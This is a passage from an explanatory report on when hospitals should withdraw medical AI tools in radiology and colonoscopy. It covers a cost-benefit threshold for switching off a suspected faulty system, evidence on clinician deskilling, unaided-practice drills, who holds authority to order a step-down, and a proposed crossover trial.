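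Some of the burden falls on other hospitals. The American Hospital Association (2023) reported that an attack on four hospitals led to more patients and longer waits at two neighbouring emergency departments. A service that plans to send its unread scans elsewhere should check that the receiving service doesn't depend on the same AI.

Returning to normal also takes work. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a 2020 attack on a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network, after which staff had to send images to the archive by hand and dictate reports again. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that it took four months to regain consistent access to the imaging archive after a national attack in Ireland. A radiology service that loses its AI should have much less to repair, provided the images are still available.

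### When stepping down does more good than harm

A service that suspects a fault has to weigh these delays and the loss of a useful tool against the harm that a faulty one could do. It should step down when

p × H > (1 − p) × B + C

where p is the chance that the AI is failing, H is the harm that stepping down avoids if it is failing, B is the benefit lost if it is working, and C is the cost of the change itself. This means that p has to be greater than

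(B + C) / (B + H)

The earlier example, based on the trial by Everett and colleagues, left out C. It used scores of 75% without AI, 85% with a working model and an invented 55% with a faulty one, so switching off made sense if the chance of a fault was above one in three. If the change also causes delay and confusion equivalent to losing 2 points, the threshold rises to 12 in 30, or 40%.

This threshold rises as the AI gets better:

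| Score with working AI | Score without AI | Benefit lost (B) | Harm avoided (H) | Switch off if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 5 | 20 | 28% |
| 85% | 75% | 10 | 20 | 40% |
| 90% | 75% | 15 | 20 | 49% |
| 95% | 75% | 20 | 20 | 55% |
| 90% | 69% | 21 | 14 | 66% |

The 90% is close to the AI's score alone in that trial, so a service could reach it if doctors learned to use the advice better. The last row assumes that doctors' unaided accuracy has also fallen by six points. This raises the threshold because switching off a working AI now loses more accuracy and switching off a faulty one regains less. If unaided doctors became as inaccurate as doctors using the faulty AI, switching it off would never be worthwhile.

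The smaller step in the same example is to show doctors the AI's opinion only after they make their own diagnosis. If this step causes a loss of 1 point, the threshold rises from about 23% to 31%.

One alarm can leave the chance of a fault below these thresholds. Suppose the AI develops a fault in one week out of 100, and a weekly check catches 80% of faults but also gives a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks. After one alarm, the chance of a fault is about 14%. This is high enough to justify an immediate test on cases with known answers, but too low to justify either of the two steps. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 72%, which is high enough to justify switching the AI off in every row of the table.

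The calculation treats all errors as equal, but a service should step down sooner if the suspected fault could kill someone, such as a missed brain bleed, and the automation usually saves only a little time.

The benefit a colonoscopy service would lose by stepping down is uncertain. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on US veterans' hospitals, some of which were chosen at random to receive AI. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it, so the changes differed by about 5 percentage points. Withdrawing a working tool from the hospitals that received it would probably lead them to miss more adenomas.

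It is less clear that a service that stepped down from AI would miss many dangerous growths. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies, in which AI was associated with a higher adenoma detection rate (29.5% instead of 27.3%) but not with finding a greater number of advanced adenomas. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors there found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study did not randomise patients, so differences between the two groups might also explain this.

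GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a more favourable result from US health records, with interval cancer at nearly half the rate of earlier practice. But other things may have improved over the same years. Budzyń and colleagues also note that the randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI over the old standard of care if doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at unaided colonoscopy by using AI on other days. For a service deciding whether to step down now, though, the doctors' current unaided performance is the right comparison, even if using AI has made it worse.

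### Practising without AI

A service can find out how its clinicians perform without AI before it has to rely on them alone. van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. Ong and colleagues suggest minimum amounts of unaided practice, possibly with quotas. They note that Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly, which few other specialties do after doctors qualify.

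Nobody has established how much practice is enough. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, but their unaided detection fell. The Japanese centre had AI in half its rooms, and unaided detection did not fall. If the decline in Poland was real deskilling, regular unaided work does not reliably prevent it. The FAA's warning against setting quotas for manual flying without good evidence seems to apply here, and a hospital would do better to set a minimum level of performance than a minimum number of cases.

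Unaided practice makes care worse when the AI is useful. In the German mammography study, radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI. If a service screening 100,000 women a year read 2% of examinations without AI, it might find two fewer cancers. The service could avoid most of this loss by showing radiologists the AI's result after they record their own findings.

However, radiologists who expect this second check may not try as hard. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. The service could mix in some archived cases that have known answers and no AI check, without telling radiologists which ones they are.

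Clinicians need to notice when they should step down and work well once the AI is gone, and drills can test both abilities. Ong and colleagues suggest unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI, which show how well clinicians work without it. They cite *Monitoring human dependence on AI systems with reliance drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), which proposes testing whether people can recognise mistakes in AI advice. Planting such mistakes shows whether clinicians would notice that they need to step down, but a service should do this only in simulations or archived cases, where the mistakes can't harm a patient.

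Trainees may never have had the unaided skill that these drills are meant to preserve. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they reach basic competence. Levartovsky and Kopylov, writing in the same correspondence as van de Sande, recommend regular sessions without AI for trainee endoscopists. The Norwegian results don't support a complete ban, because the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI and were no worse afterwards. But all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

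### Who may order a step-down

A pilot can disconnect the autopilot without asking anyone. A radiologist can ignore the AI's advice on one mammogram, but probably can't double the number of readings for everyone else. Ong and colleagues do not say who should make that decision in a hospital or how quickly.

Clinicians may see a problem coming but lack the authority to act. Before the Swedish outage, clinical staff suggested a full-scale test of the new software, but the organisation rejected the idea, mainly for lack of resources. Insufficient server capacity caused the outage, and the test would probably have revealed it.

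*Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of experts in western Austria, calls for tested outage procedures and explicit responsibility for "go/no-go" decisions. For AI, a service could divide that responsibility by how many patients the decision affects:

| Decision | Who could make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard or hide the AI for one patient | The treating clinician | Any doubt |
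| Put the AI after the clinician's own reading for a session | The senior clinician on duty | A run of unexplained errors or overrides |
| Switch the AI off across the service | A named clinical lead, with a deputy at all hours | Two independent alarms, or one serious confirmed error |
| Switch it back on | The clinical lead, with the technical team | A found cause, or a passed test on known cases |

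This division is a suggestion that no study has tested. It makes stepping down easier than re-engaging, because a wrong step-down usually does less harm than relying on a faulty system again. The clinical lead should be able to call in extra staff, because switching off the automation without them will create a backlog. If the lead is judged on waiting times, someone else should also be able to order a step-down.

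The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires hospitals that use high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hospitals must also suspend use if they have reason to believe that the system presents a risk. These duties take effect later than the Act's first rules. The Act sets no time limit for returning to unaided work and no minimum amount of practice.

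Professional guidance is also at an early stage. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely, according to Pedersen and colleagues. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that a 2025 US guideline made no recommendation on AI-assisted colonoscopy. Ong and colleagues want regulators to consider how to regulate the clinician and the AI together, not just the device.

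### A trial of graded and complete withdrawal

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same clinicians work under each condition in a random order. These trials could also compare ways of stepping down. Breast screening would suit these trials because services keep the images and eventually learn which women had cancer.

The first part would use archived mammograms, so that researchers could make the AI faulty without endangering anyone. Radiologists would work with AI until they received a warning that it might be unreliable. In half the sessions the warning would be true. They would then follow one of three instructions:

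1. Continue as usual.
2. Record their own finding before seeing the AI's, and switch the AI off if doubts remain after a set number of cases.
3. Switch the AI off immediately.

Every radiologist would first read a set of cases without AI as a baseline. After the warning, the researchers would measure missed cancers, false alarms and reading time in successive blocks of cases. Recovery time would be how long a group took to return to its baseline accuracy. The researchers would estimate H from the sessions with a faulty AI and B from those with a working AI. Some sessions should contain a fault but no warning, because otherwise the trial would leave out the time radiologists take to notice the fault.

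The second part would measure how withdrawing a working AI affects real services. Each service would run normally on most days and use graded or complete withdrawal on randomly chosen days. Complete withdrawal would mean a return to two human readers. The researchers would record recalls, cancers found, delays, overtime and the time needed to clear the backlog. They could also vary how long radiologists had gone without unaided practice, from a day to six months, to learn how often a service needs to hold drills.

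Measuring patient outcomes would require a very large trial. Detecting a difference between 6.7 and 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women with 80% power takes about 97,000 women in each group, before allowing for differences between services. Interval cancers are even rarer and take years to appear. In colonoscopy, the same formula gives about 820 patients per group to detect a fall as large as the Polish one. Researchers could therefore begin with colonoscopy. As the graded step, doctors would inspect each section of bowel unaided before turning the AI on for a second look.

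The researchers should decide beforehand which result would change practice. For example, services could adopt graded withdrawal as their default if it led to no more missed cancers than complete withdrawal when the AI was faulty, and shorter delays when the AI was working properly.
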